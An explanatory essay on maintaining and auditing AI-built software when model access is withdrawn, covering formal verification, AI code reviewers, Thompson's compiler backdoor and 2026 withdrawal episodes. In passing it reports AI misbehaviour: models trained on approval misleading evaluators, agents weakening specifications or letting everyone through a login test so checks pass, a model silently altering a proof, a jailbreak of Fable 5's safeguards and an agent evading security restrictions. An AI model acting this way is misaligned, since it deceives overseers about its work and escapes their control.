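No one has suggested that SkySolver was incomprehensible, but even if its engineers had understood every line, the schedulers could not have done its work by hand. There are about 10¹⁵⁸ ways to match 100 crews with 100 flights, before considering rest rules or which aircraft a pilot may fly. Southwest recovered by making the problem small enough for people to solve. Firms that plan for withdrawal may therefore need a reduced service they can run by hand, as well as staff who can repair the software.

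Delta Air Lines had similar trouble in July 2024, after a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled Windows computers around the world. Its crew-tracking software could not keep up with the resulting changes to crew schedules, and Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

Time pressure mattered more in the failure of Britain's air traffic control system on 28 August 2023. A program that processes flight plans shut down when it met a plan containing two places with the same code, one in North Dakota and one in France. Controllers had about four hours of stored plans. After that, staff had to enter new ones by hand, at about 60 an hour compared with the program's several hundred. The software's manufacturer had people who could understand the program, but the engineers on duty did not call it until more than four hours after the failure, when the stored plans had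 run out. The manufacturer then found the cause quickly.

The shipping company Maersk coped better with manual work. In June 2017 malicious software destroyed most of its computer systems. Staff booked containers by phone, on paper and through private messaging accounts while technicians rebuilt the network in ten days. The company's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said volume fell by only 20%. This is the company's own figure, but it is plausible because containers can wait on a dock for a few days, whereas flight crews reach their legal limit on working hours.

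Coding agents built none of these systems, and evidence of logistics software that its owners cannot understand is thin. No public account appears to describe a warehouse, port or airline with this problem, but companies keep their planning systems private, so the lack of reports does not prove much. Optimisation software is also easier to audit because a plan is usually much simpler to check than to find. A checker can confirm that each pilot in a crew schedule is in the right city, has rested long enough and may fly the aircraft, without knowing how the software produced the schedule.

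Google's choice for its own data centres also shows that owners sometimes consider readability. AlphaEvolve produced a short rule for assigning computing jobs to machines, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the fleet's computing capacity. Google preferred the rule to a neural network trained for the same task, partly because it performed better and partly because engineers could read it, debug it and predict what it would do. Google did not have to give up any performance for readability, but a company whose unreadable planner saved it 5% more fuel would have a harder choice.

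## Attempts to check a system without understanding it

An airline can check that a crew schedule obeys the rest rules without knowing how its software found the schedule. Formal verification extends this idea to programs. People write a precise statement of what a program must do, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the program always does it. Nobody has to understand the proof, so an AI system can write it.

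### A small proof and its checker

Suppose a program has to return the larger of two whole numbers, a and b, neither of them negative.

1. The specification lists the conditions that the result, m, must meet: m ≥ a, m ≥ b, and either m = a or m = b.
2. The program compares the two numbers. If a ≥ b it returns a, and otherwise it returns b.
3. The proof has two cases. If a ≥ b, then m = a, which is at least as large as both numbers. If a < b, then m = b, which is also at least as large as both. Either way, m equals one of the two numbers.
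4. The checker, which is itself a program, goes through the proof and accepts a step only if it follows by a fixed rule of logic from the program's text or from earlier steps.

These two cases cover every possible pair of numbers, far more than a tester could ever try.

The user has to trust the checker, but not whoever wrote the program or the proof, because the checker rejects any proof with a wrong step. Proof assistants, the programs people use to write such proofs, usually confine the checking to a core of several thousand lines of code. At 200 lines an hour, one person could read a 5,000-line core in 25 hours, and everyone who uses the proof assistant relies on the same core.

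She also has to trust that the specification describes what she wants. If it left out the condition that m equals a or b, a program that returned a + b would meet it, and the checker would accept a proof of that. Likewise, a payment program that never charges anybody satisfies a rule against charging a customer twice.

### What it took to verify seL4

The best-known verified program is seL4, an operating-system kernel (unrelated to the chip kernels described earlier). It controls a computer's memory and which programs may communicate. In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that the kernel's C code conforms to an abstract specification.

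| | Size or effort |
|---|---|
| C code | 8,700 lines |
| Abstract specification | 4,900 lines |
| Proof, including libraries and generated parts | 200,000 lines |
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 person-years |
| Proof, including new tools and libraries | About 20 person-years |

The seL4 proof has about 23 lines for every line of C. It took 20 person-years, which at 2,000 working hours a year is more than four and a half hours per line of C, while a reviewer reading 200 lines an hour spends 18 seconds on each. About 11 of the 20 person-years went into seL4 itself, and the team thought it could verify a similar kernel in six. Earlier testing had found 16 faults in the C code, and the verification found another 144.

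The proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and about 600 lines of assembly code (instructions written almost directly for the processor) were correct. Researchers later removed the assumption about the compiler for some processors by checking the compiled instructions against the C code.

The specification is also more than half as long as the program, so reading it instead of the program would save less than half the reading. But the team later proved security properties that are much shorter to state, such as that one program cannot change another's data without permission. An auditor interested only in those properties could read far less.

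### AI-written code with proofs

At seL4's original rate, verifying the million unread lines of code at the financial services company would take about 2,300 person-years. Few owners would pay for that, so formal verification of AI-built systems depends on AI writing the proofs.

In 2025, language models' success at writing programs with proofs of correctness depended heavily on the verification language. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave models thousands of formal specifications and, for each one, asked for a program and a proof that the program met it. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Tools for Dafny and Verus search for much of the proof automatically, whereas a Lean user usually has to supply more of it.

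Those models received finished specifications. Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) also tested whether models could write specifications, using *VERINA*, a set of 189 programming tasks in Lean. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote correct code for 61.4% of the tasks and successful proofs for only 3.6%. Its specifications were sound and complete in 51% of cases, so nearly half either ruled out correct programs or allowed wrong ones.

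The proof figure is surely out of date, because in September 2026 a newer OpenAI model turned a 166-page research paper into a Lean proof in 17 hours. Models have probably improved at writing specifications too, but the checker, which rejects every faulty proof, cannot detect a faulty specification. Ye and colleagues could detect bad specifications only because they had good ones for comparison, which the owner of a new system would lack.

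*When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), by Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura, describes how Claude rewrote zlib, a widely used data compression library, in Lean with little human guidance. Claude also proved that decompressing compressed data always gives back the original. This guarantee is useful, but a program that left the data unchanged would also meet it.

In April 2026 the programming-language researcher Kiran Gopinathan tested the Lean version with a very large number of automatically generated inputs. He found no memory faults in the verified code, but he found one in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program uses. He could also crash the program's code for reading archive files, which no theorem covered.

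Human-made proofs have the same weakness. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang et al., 2017) reports 16 bugs in three verified programs that run across several computers. Most arose where verified code met unverified code and one side relied on a false assumption about the other. None were in the verified communication methods.

An agent told to make a proof succeed could also weaken the specification, much as StrongDM's early agents passed a login test by letting everyone in. Owners can prevent this by keeping the specification where agents cannot edit it and having a person read every change.

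### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Mathematicians have recently had to decide how far to rely on many machine-made arguments that few people can follow. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, most of them written by a model it has not released. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. The manuscripts form 372 families, which can each include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs.

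About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). If each family has one main result, a computer had checked about 156 of the 372. OpenAI promised in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* to add more Lean proofs, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave the same share at the end of November.

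OpenAI revised 14 manuscripts and withdrew three others within a day. A wrong sign had invalidated the central argument of one withdrawn manuscript and a construction that the other two used. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit, whereas Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts. Lean would reject an argument that depended on a wrong sign, so presumably no machine-checked proof covered that step.

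Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The company had been more cautious in August, when it released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* with Lean proofs and took responsibility for their correctness. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and an expert on Lean, looked at 30 of the October manuscripts in his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and he found only one that was formally verified.

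Somebody has to read the argument to check a result that has no Lean proof, and the writing makes that hard. A mathematician reported in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague had tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile was less critical and said the papers he looked at were better at citing other authors. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but worries about serious errors among the majority that have not been verified.

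Outsiders sometimes have neither a formal proof nor a text to read. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have solved part of another famous problem, about the mathematics underlying particle physics. The company has kept the 1,147-page argument private while a committee of five physicists checks whether it is correct.

### When the proof and the paper differ

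Even a valid Lean proof may leave the argument in the accompanying paper unchecked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) illustrate this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* with the claim that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The claim is true, because p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave ChatGPT a false proof that factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 when x = 0. When they asked for this argument in Lean, the model corrected the factors without mentioning it and returned a valid proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might conclude that the original argument was sound.

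They found similar differences between the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's most famous result. In September 2026 the company announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. One estimate in the paper requires a function to have four more derivatives than the result it controls, while the nearest Lean version requires five, so the Lean code proves something weaker at that point. Another estimate differs in both its formula and its argument.

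According to Hindustan Times, Anders Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, but a different one from the paper's. OpenAI said its models might have found two distinct proofs. The main theorem is therefore probably correct, but a mathematician who borrows an estimate from the paper may be relying on something nobody has checked. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can translate ambiguous mathematical writing faithfully in every case. This result concerns the worst case, and people can still compare a given paper with its formal version.

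An engineer would be in the same position if an AI system gave her a verified program and a plain-language account of how it works. The checker would have verified the program but not the account, which she would need in order to change the program.

### Verified results that nobody can explain

Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, considered this problem before the October release. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) writes that after someone finds a proof, others verify it, explain it clearly and absorb it into their own work, and eventually a better version enters the textbooks. AI speeds up finding and verifying proofs much more than the later steps, so he expects verified proofs to pile up faster than people can learn from them. A website for problems posed by Paul Erdős already holds dozens of AI-generated proof submissions, many of which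 no expert has yet volunteered to check and vouch for.

Tao suggests that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He would treat a proof that no human can explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it, partly because he sees human understanding as one of the purposes of mathematics. People who need only a true answer could accept less. A bank might be content with a verified program that none of its staff could explain, at least until it had to change the program.

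Others doubt that the gap will last. Levent Doğan of Munich asked why AI should become extremely good at proving theorems yet stay unable to explain them. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) replies that it makes no such assumption and asks only that mathematicians wait for the explanation before accepting a proof. It also quotes a commentator who finds the machines' proofs badly written but not unreadable. Even if AI can eventually explain its proofs, that ability is of little use to people who have lost access to the AI.

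### Changing a verified system

Software has to change, and each change can invalidate the proof that was written for it. The seL4 team reported that one new feature altered less than 5% of the kernel's code but broke several facts that the rest of the proof relied on. Re-verifying the kernel took about one person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort. Larger additions that interacted with much of the kernel, including support for interrupts and a new way of managing memory, took one and a half to two person-years. Small local changes took much less work.

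The team also pointed out that a verified kernel needs almost no bug fixing, which is a large part of ordinary maintenance. The owner of a verified system that lost its AI could therefore probably run it for longer before needing a repair. She could also keep using the checker, because it is an ordinary program, and the old proof would still hold for the old code.

A verified program would become difficult to maintain without AI as soon as its requirements changed. If a regulator changed how banks must record payments, for example, engineers might have to alter 500 lines. Proving the new lines at seL4's original rate would take about 2,300 hours, not counting repairs to the rest of the proof. The engineers could install the change without a proof, but then the program as a whole would no longer be verified.

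They would also face a proof that nobody had read. That does no harm while the program stays the same, but an engineer who has to repair the proof needs to know why each part is there. If an AI system wrote 200,000 lines of it, nobody ever had the kind of understanding of the proof that Naur called the theory of a program.

Proofs need upkeep even when the program does not change, because a new version of a shared library they rely on can break them. Owners can avoid this by keeping the old versions, as long as those still run on current machines. Mathematicians already distinguish a formal proof that a checker accepts from one that people can read, maintain and reuse. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) attributes this distinction to a report that the mathematician Maryna Viazovska co-wrote.

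If AI remains available, much of this work could take far less time. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, the mathematical consultant John Cook (2026) estimated that formalising the Navier–Stokes paper by hand would take about 132,800 person-hours. This is a rough figure, since it assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as long as a textbook page. OpenAI reported that its model took 17 hours. An owner might sensibly verify everything at that speed, and then lack the labour to repeat the work even once if the AI were withdrawn.

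### Whether AI explanations and reviewers help people find faults

Most programs have no formal specification. Their owners could instead ask an AI system to explain the code or look for faults in it. In their experiment, Yan and colleagues found that explanations help people understand new code, at least for a while. But an auditor also has to notice when the code or the explanation is wrong.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission test questions with advice from an AI system. Explanations from the system made people more likely to accept its advice, whether or not it was right, and did not make the human-AI teams more accurate.

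Training a model to please its evaluators can make its errors harder to catch. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared models before and after training on human approval. The training did not make the models better at the tasks, but evaluators with only a few minutes per answer became more likely to accept wrong answers. Their rate of accepting wrong programs rose by about 18 percentage points. The trained model wrote less readable programs and made fewer of the mistakes that people usually check for.

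AI reviewers, which point out faults without defending the code, have done better. At OpenAI, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a model to criticise code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* reports that the model caught more planted bugs than the contractors the company paid to review code, but also reported problems that did not exist. People who worked with the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone and raised fewer false alarms.

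*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports a smaller benefit in an experiment with 29 experienced programmers. Those who started from an AI-written review considered most of its comments valid. They found more low-severity problems than those who worked alone, but not more high-severity ones, and they saved no time. They also tended to look mainly at the places the AI had marked. This focus may make reviewers less likely to find a fault that the AI missed.

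That matters more when the reviewing model resembles the one that wrote the code. Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, 9% of faults get past both, but if they miss the same faults, 30% do and the second reviewer adds nothing. A firm can estimate which case applies by planting known faults, as both experiments did, and counting how many survive each review.

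A model's verdict on work that nobody can check is weak evidence. When the mathematician writing in Information Age asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the high-profile October results, the reply described the result as "a serious hallucination". Only a reader who could follow the proof would know whether that was a correct warning or a mistake by an older model.

### Thompson's compiler

Even a careful reader of source code can miss a fault that is not in the source code. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed how this could happen in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). Programmers usually write a compiler in the language it compiles, so they need an existing compiled copy to build the next version, and Thompson's attack uses that copy.

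1. The attacker changes the compiler so that whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password that lets him in. Anyone who reads the compiler's source code could notice this.
2. He adds a second change. Whenever the compiler compiles a compiler, it inserts both changes.
3. He compiles this version, keeps the resulting machine instructions and restores the original, clean source code.

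Anyone who then builds the compiler from clean source with the tainted copy gets another tainted copy. Reading the source code of the login program and the compiler does not reveal the tampering. Thompson concluded that people cannot trust code they did not entirely create themselves. Taken literally, that rules out trusting nearly all software, including a proof checker built with a tainted compiler.

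David A. Wheeler's remedy uses the suspect compiled copy (A), its source code (S), and an independent compiler (T). *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) gives the full method.

1. Compile S with T. The result, X, consists of different machine instructions from A, because T generates code in its own way. But X should behave as S prescribes.
2. Compile S again, this time with X, to get Y.
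3. Compare Y with A, bit by bit.

If A is clean and was compiled from S by itself, then A and Y both come from compiling the same source with compilers that behave identically, so they should match exactly. If A contains the trick, the files differ, because Y does not contain it. The method requires the compiler to give the same output every time it compiles the same source. T can be slow, old or even malicious, provided it does not contain a matching trick. Wheeler applied the method to GCC, a widely used compiler, and to a Lisp compiler he knew was tainted, where it exposed the tampering.

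Users of formal proofs can take a similar precaution by running a proof through a second checker that someone else wrote. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) points out that each of OpenAI's August results came with a formal proof that a machine can re-check, so they could be checked this way.

Wheeler's method depends on T being independent, which may become harder to arrange if the same few models write or maintain most compilers. It also cannot test an AI system that turns a written request into code, because the system may write a different program each time, so a mismatch would prove nothing. At best, the method shows only that the machine instructions correspond to the source code. Somebody still has to find out what the source code does, which is hard if it has a million lines that nobody has read.

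### Requiring designs that people can read

Owners, customers or regulators could instead insist that people be able to read vital systems. Some industries come close to this. The main standard for airliner software, DO-178C, asks developers to trace code to written requirements, and for the most critical software it calls for a check by someone other than the author. Gerard Holzmann of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory proposed ten rules for safety-critical code in *The Power of Ten* (2006). One limits a function to what fits on a printed page, about 60 lines. A program can enforce that rule, even on AI-written code.

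The main argument for requiring readable designs is that readability helps with both auditing and repair. A proof covers only the properties someone specified, and measuring a radio chip does not show an engineer how to redesign it. A person who understands a system can notice a fault nobody thought to specify, and can change the system after a withdrawal. Readable designs may also sacrifice less performance than people assume. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that simple models often predict as well as opaque ones when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised categories. Google's readable rule for assigning jobs to machines is a similar case.

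Making a system's work easier to check sometimes limits how well it performs. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained models to solve grade-school mathematics problems. Rewarding only correct answers made the solutions harder to follow, and people with little time made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging them. Also rewarding solutions that a smaller model could check made them easier for people to judge, but the models' accuracy improved only about half as much. These were short problems with known answers, so the loss may not be the same size for software.

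Requiring a person to actually read all the code limits how much a firm can produce. In the earlier example, five readers cover 100,000 of the 250,000 lines that arrive each month, so the rule would cut the firm's new code by 60% unless it hired more people. The loss in useful software would probably be smaller. Demirer and colleagues found that releases grew far more slowly than commits, which suggests that much of the extra code adds little for customers.

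Style rules take less effort to enforce, but they are also easier to satisfy without making the code easier to understand. An agent can split a long function into ten short ones that make sense only together. Tao noticed a related problem in AI-written mathematics. Human authors tend to leave signs of difficulty in the hard parts of an argument, such as an unusually careful lemma, and readers learn where to slow down. Smooth machine-written text lacks those signs, so it can be easy to read but hard to learn from. A better test would be to have an engineer explain part of the system and then change it without AI, as a software version of Tao's expert talk.

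Owners could also apply the requirement to only part of the system. They could require people to read and understand each module's specification, and let AI write the module's code in any form, provided a proof shows that the code meets the specification. If the AI became unavailable and the module needed a change, engineers would discard the code and write a plainer version to the amended specification. The new code might be slower and would probably lack a proof, but the engineers would know what it had to do. This resembles Naur's advice to throw away a dead program and start again, except that his programmers had to work out the problem afresh. It would not help where the plainer code is too slow to use, as it might be for a program that matches thousands of flight crews to flights during a storm.

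## Episodes in which access to an AI model was withdrawn

In 2026 several organisations lost access to an AI model they were using, or learned that they soon would. These episodes are the closest thing to a field test of withdrawal, but they cover only the milder cases, the loss of one model or one supplier while capable models from other companies stayed available.

A program that calls a model while it runs, such as an assistant that answers customers' questions, stops working immediately when access is withdrawn. A program that the model wrote but that does not call it keeps running, and its owner may not notice the loss until the program needs a change. Most public accounts from 2026 concern tools and systems that call a model, so they provide more information about switching suppliers than about taking over code.

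| Episode | Notice | Time without access | What remained available | What customers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | None | 19 days for Fable 5 | Older Claude models, all other suppliers | Two models |
| OpenAI's plan to stop supplying Cursor, August 2026 | 76 days | None, because OpenAI reversed the plan | Other suppliers' models | One supplier, had it gone ahead |
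| US Defense Department's removal of Claude, 2026 | Six months | Indefinite | Models from several rivals | One supplier |
| OpenAI's retirement of GPT-5 and o3, December 2026 | Six months | Permanent | Newer OpenAI models, all other suppliers | A few models |
| Italy's block on ChatGPT, 2023 | None | Four weeks | Other AI tools | One supplier's main product |

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

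Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered the company to keep foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user.

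The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their method got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic says that weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. The company had an interest in playing down the report. But if Anthropic is right, customers could not have predicted the order by comparing Fable 5's capabilities with those of other models.

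The immediate effect on organisations was limited, according to TechTarget's *Anthropic models' foreign national ban exposes AI dependency risks*, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days. Customers could go back to the Claude models they had used the week before. A firm that produced 250,000 lines of code a month and moved all its work to Fable 5 on the first day would have had about 25,000 lines from the new model by the Friday, which one person could read in 125 hours. After two years it would have had six million lines, which would take one person 30,000 hours to read, and going back to an older model might have been much harder.

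TechTarget's summary mentions disruption at firms that had already built the models into critical work, but the executives it interviewed spoke mainly about future risk. Hamilton Mann of the Artificial Integrity Institute found the case unsettling because firms normally know in advance what export controls will keep them from having. A chip maker knows which countries it may not sell to and plans around that. This order withdrew models that firms might already have trained staff on and put into their products.

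If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, the order could also have divided teams, with some of a system's maintainers keeping access to the model while others lost it. Kishore Khandavalli, who runs two software companies, told TechTarget that many of the engineers building American AI are foreign nationals working legally in the United States.

The government restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day on Anthropic's own services and later on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. It came with a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks risky requests. Anthropic says the classifier stops the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, so a team that relied on Fable 5 for repairs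 would sometimes get help from a weaker model even after regaining access.

### OpenAI's reversal over Cursor

The financial company with the million-line backlog had adopted Cursor, a coding tool that lets programmers choose among models from several suppliers. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to the tool on 12 November.

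OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says the company could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. It pointed out that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company, xAI, had violated OpenAI's terms. Twitter and xAI are now both part of SpaceX. OpenAI's contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel within a limited time after a change of owner, and OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided for.

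OpenAI did not carry out the cut-off. On 12 November it extended access without setting a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tool, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, now offers OpenAI's whole GPT-6 family. OpenAI says the deal includes stronger protections over the use of its models and their output. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), and Clubic notes that OpenAI has not explained why it reversed its decision.

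Even if OpenAI had gone ahead, Cursor's users could have switched to another supplier's model without changing tools. Anthropic announced that it would expand its computing power to support Claude in Cursor (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI stops supplying AI models to SpaceX subsidiary Cursor*). Developers who preferred OpenAI's models could also have bought access from OpenAI directly and connected it to Cursor themselves, but several of Cursor's most convenient features work only with models that Cursor itself supplies (Popular AI, 2026, *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off*).

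In August, OpenAI said it would not give Cursor any future models, a part of its plan that could take effect before November. Users who wanted OpenAI's newest models had to look elsewhere until the December agreement, but this restriction alone would not have stopped anything they had already built from working.

### Seven months to replace Claude

The US Defense Department removed Anthropic's model, Claude, from systems in daily use. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an analysis Harris and Cho wrote for Congress, reports that the department had used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. The department and Anthropic fell out because Anthropic wanted to prohibit the use of its model for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately,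 but gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out.

By 1 May the department had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies in classified systems. In June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

The Pentagon still missed the deadline at the end of August. Punto Informatico's *Claude di Anthropic non viene più usato dal Pentagono* reports that the change took about a month longer than planned because Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that the military uses to plan attacks and choose targets. El Colombiano's *El Pentágono dejó de utilizar las herramientas de Anthropic como Claude*, which relays a BBC report, gives the same reason. Analysts meanwhile kept using Claude, including for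 operations against Iran. In October a spokesperson confirmed that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. The department has not disclosed which models took over, though Punto Informatico's article says they are almost certainly OpenAI's.

The court cases may also have slowed the work. The government had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked one label and the president's order in March, then struck down that label on 27 August. The appeals court in Washington upheld the other label on 25 September, by two votes to one. Until that ruling, staff who expected Anthropic to win had little reason to hurry.

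ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude so that it refused work the department considered contractually authorised. A customer that cannot inspect or change a model depends on the supplier's decisions about it, even if the supplier never withdraws access.

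Replacing one supplier in a complicated system can take seven months. But Claude kept working throughout, so the department could test a replacement while still using Claude. If Claude had stopped on 27 February, as Fable 5 stopped on 12 June, staff would have had to run Maven without it until a substitute was ready, although they would probably have worked faster to get one ready. The department also had a large budget and several suppliers competing for its business.

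The public accounts describe Claude as a working part of Maven and do not mention any code it wrote. The staff who removed it had to find every place where the system called the model, connect another model and check the results, but they did not have to take over a program nobody had read. The seven-month figure is therefore a poor guide to how long an owner would need to learn an AI-built system.

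### Routine retirements and short interruptions

Most withdrawals are routine. On 11 June 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-5, o3 and several related models on 11 December, giving its usual six months' notice. According to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), requests to the old models will not pass automatically to newer ones, so any script that still names an old model will get an error. Most programs need only a change of model name, but some also need new settings because the replacements do not accept all the old ones. Customers who have trained these models further on their own data will lose those versions on the same day.

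Switching models can also change what a firm pays. Suppose a firm sends GPT-5 mini a billion tokens (fragments of words) a month and gets 100 million back. At the prices TecAdmin lists, it pays $450. The replacement OpenAI recommends, GPT-6.1 Terra, would cost $1,500 for the same amount of text. If a cheaper model, GPT-6 Luna, did the job well enough, the firm could use that for $150.

Service outages come without notice, but so far they have been short. On 10 June 2025, many users of ChatGPT and OpenAI's API got errors for more than ten hours. An outage this short mainly disrupts programs that call the model. Programmers can usually put off a change for a day, so a team has no reason to start learning code it has not read.

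A longer interruption occurred in Italy, where the data protection authority acted against ChatGPT on 31 March 2023 and OpenAI blocked the service until 28 April. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional GitHub users in Italy and other European countries. They found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered.

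That quick recovery is weak evidence that programmers soon get used to working without AI, because some of the Italians had probably reached ChatGPT by another route. Kreitmeir and Raschky also found a sharp rise in the use of tools for getting round internet blocks. ChatGPT was only four months old, so few programs can have contained much of its code, and the drop in output measures the disruption of new habits. A similar study today could be far more informative, because many developers now hand whole tasks to agents.

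OpenAI also interrupted its own work in September 2026, when it paused tool use by its most capable models after an agent got round security restrictions. The effect on its engineers would be especially interesting because they have relied on agents for longer than most, but OpenAI does not appear to have published anything about it. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), so development did not stop for long. Its engineers presumably still had less capable models, and the company could end the pause when it chose.

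No episode so far resembles the loss of all frontier models. The closest is a discussion reported by Exame, which cites Axios interviews with more than two dozen people who knew of the debates at OpenAI and Anthropic. One option is to keep future frontier models inside the laboratories, in which case customers would keep their current models but not get better ones.

### What owners can do in advance

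The advice to firms after June was mostly about replacing one model with another. Donna Wilczek, chief product and technology officer of the invoice software company Basware, told TechTarget that firms should list every point where they use AI to make a decision, and the model used, and then be able to switch to another model at each point. The Defense Department's trouble with Maven shows why the list matters, since the hardest connection to remove was deep inside another company's product.

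Chris Willis of the data company Domo warned that a substitute is easier to find for common tasks than for work that only one model does well. Many firms already use several models, he said, but mainly to control costs. A firm that sends simple work to a small model and difficult repairs to the best one still has no substitute for the best model on those repairs, even with two suppliers.

Popular AI recommends keeping prompts, project rules, tests and agent workflows in a form that does not depend on one platform. Instructions that exist only in one tool's settings may disappear along with the tool. Rules and tests kept in ordinary files are useful to people as well as to a new model, especially if they record why the system behaves as it does.

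A firm can also keep an open-weight model, one whose developer lets anyone download and run it. No supplier can switch off a copy on the firm's own computers, so this is the only form of AI that might remain available if every commercial service were lost. It needs expensive hardware and someone who can run it, and the best open models are usually weaker than the best commercial ones. The firm should also test the model on its own code beforehand, because a model that can write a small new program may still be unable to repair a large old one.

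A customer can gain time by negotiating a contract that includes a long notice period, continued access after either company changes hands, and help with moving to another supplier. Buyers of ordinary software sometimes have the source code deposited with a third party, who releases it if the seller goes out of business. A similar deposit of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, would be harder to negotiate and useless to a customer without the hardware to run it. No contract would have helped in June, because Anthropic had to obey the order whatever it had promised its customers.

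Notice helps a firm more if the firm uses it to learn the system as well as to change models. A person who reads 200 lines an hour for 100 hours a month would read about 50,000 lines in the 76 days that Cursor had. A firm with a million unread lines would need 20 readers to finish in that time, or nine if it had the six months that the Defense Department had.

Using several suppliers protects a firm only if they do not all fail at once. The Commerce Department's order covered two models from one company, but a broader order could cover every frontier model made in the United States. A foreign firm that used Claude and kept OpenAI's models as a backup would then lose both. A supplier in another country or an open-weight model the firm had already downloaded would reduce this risk.

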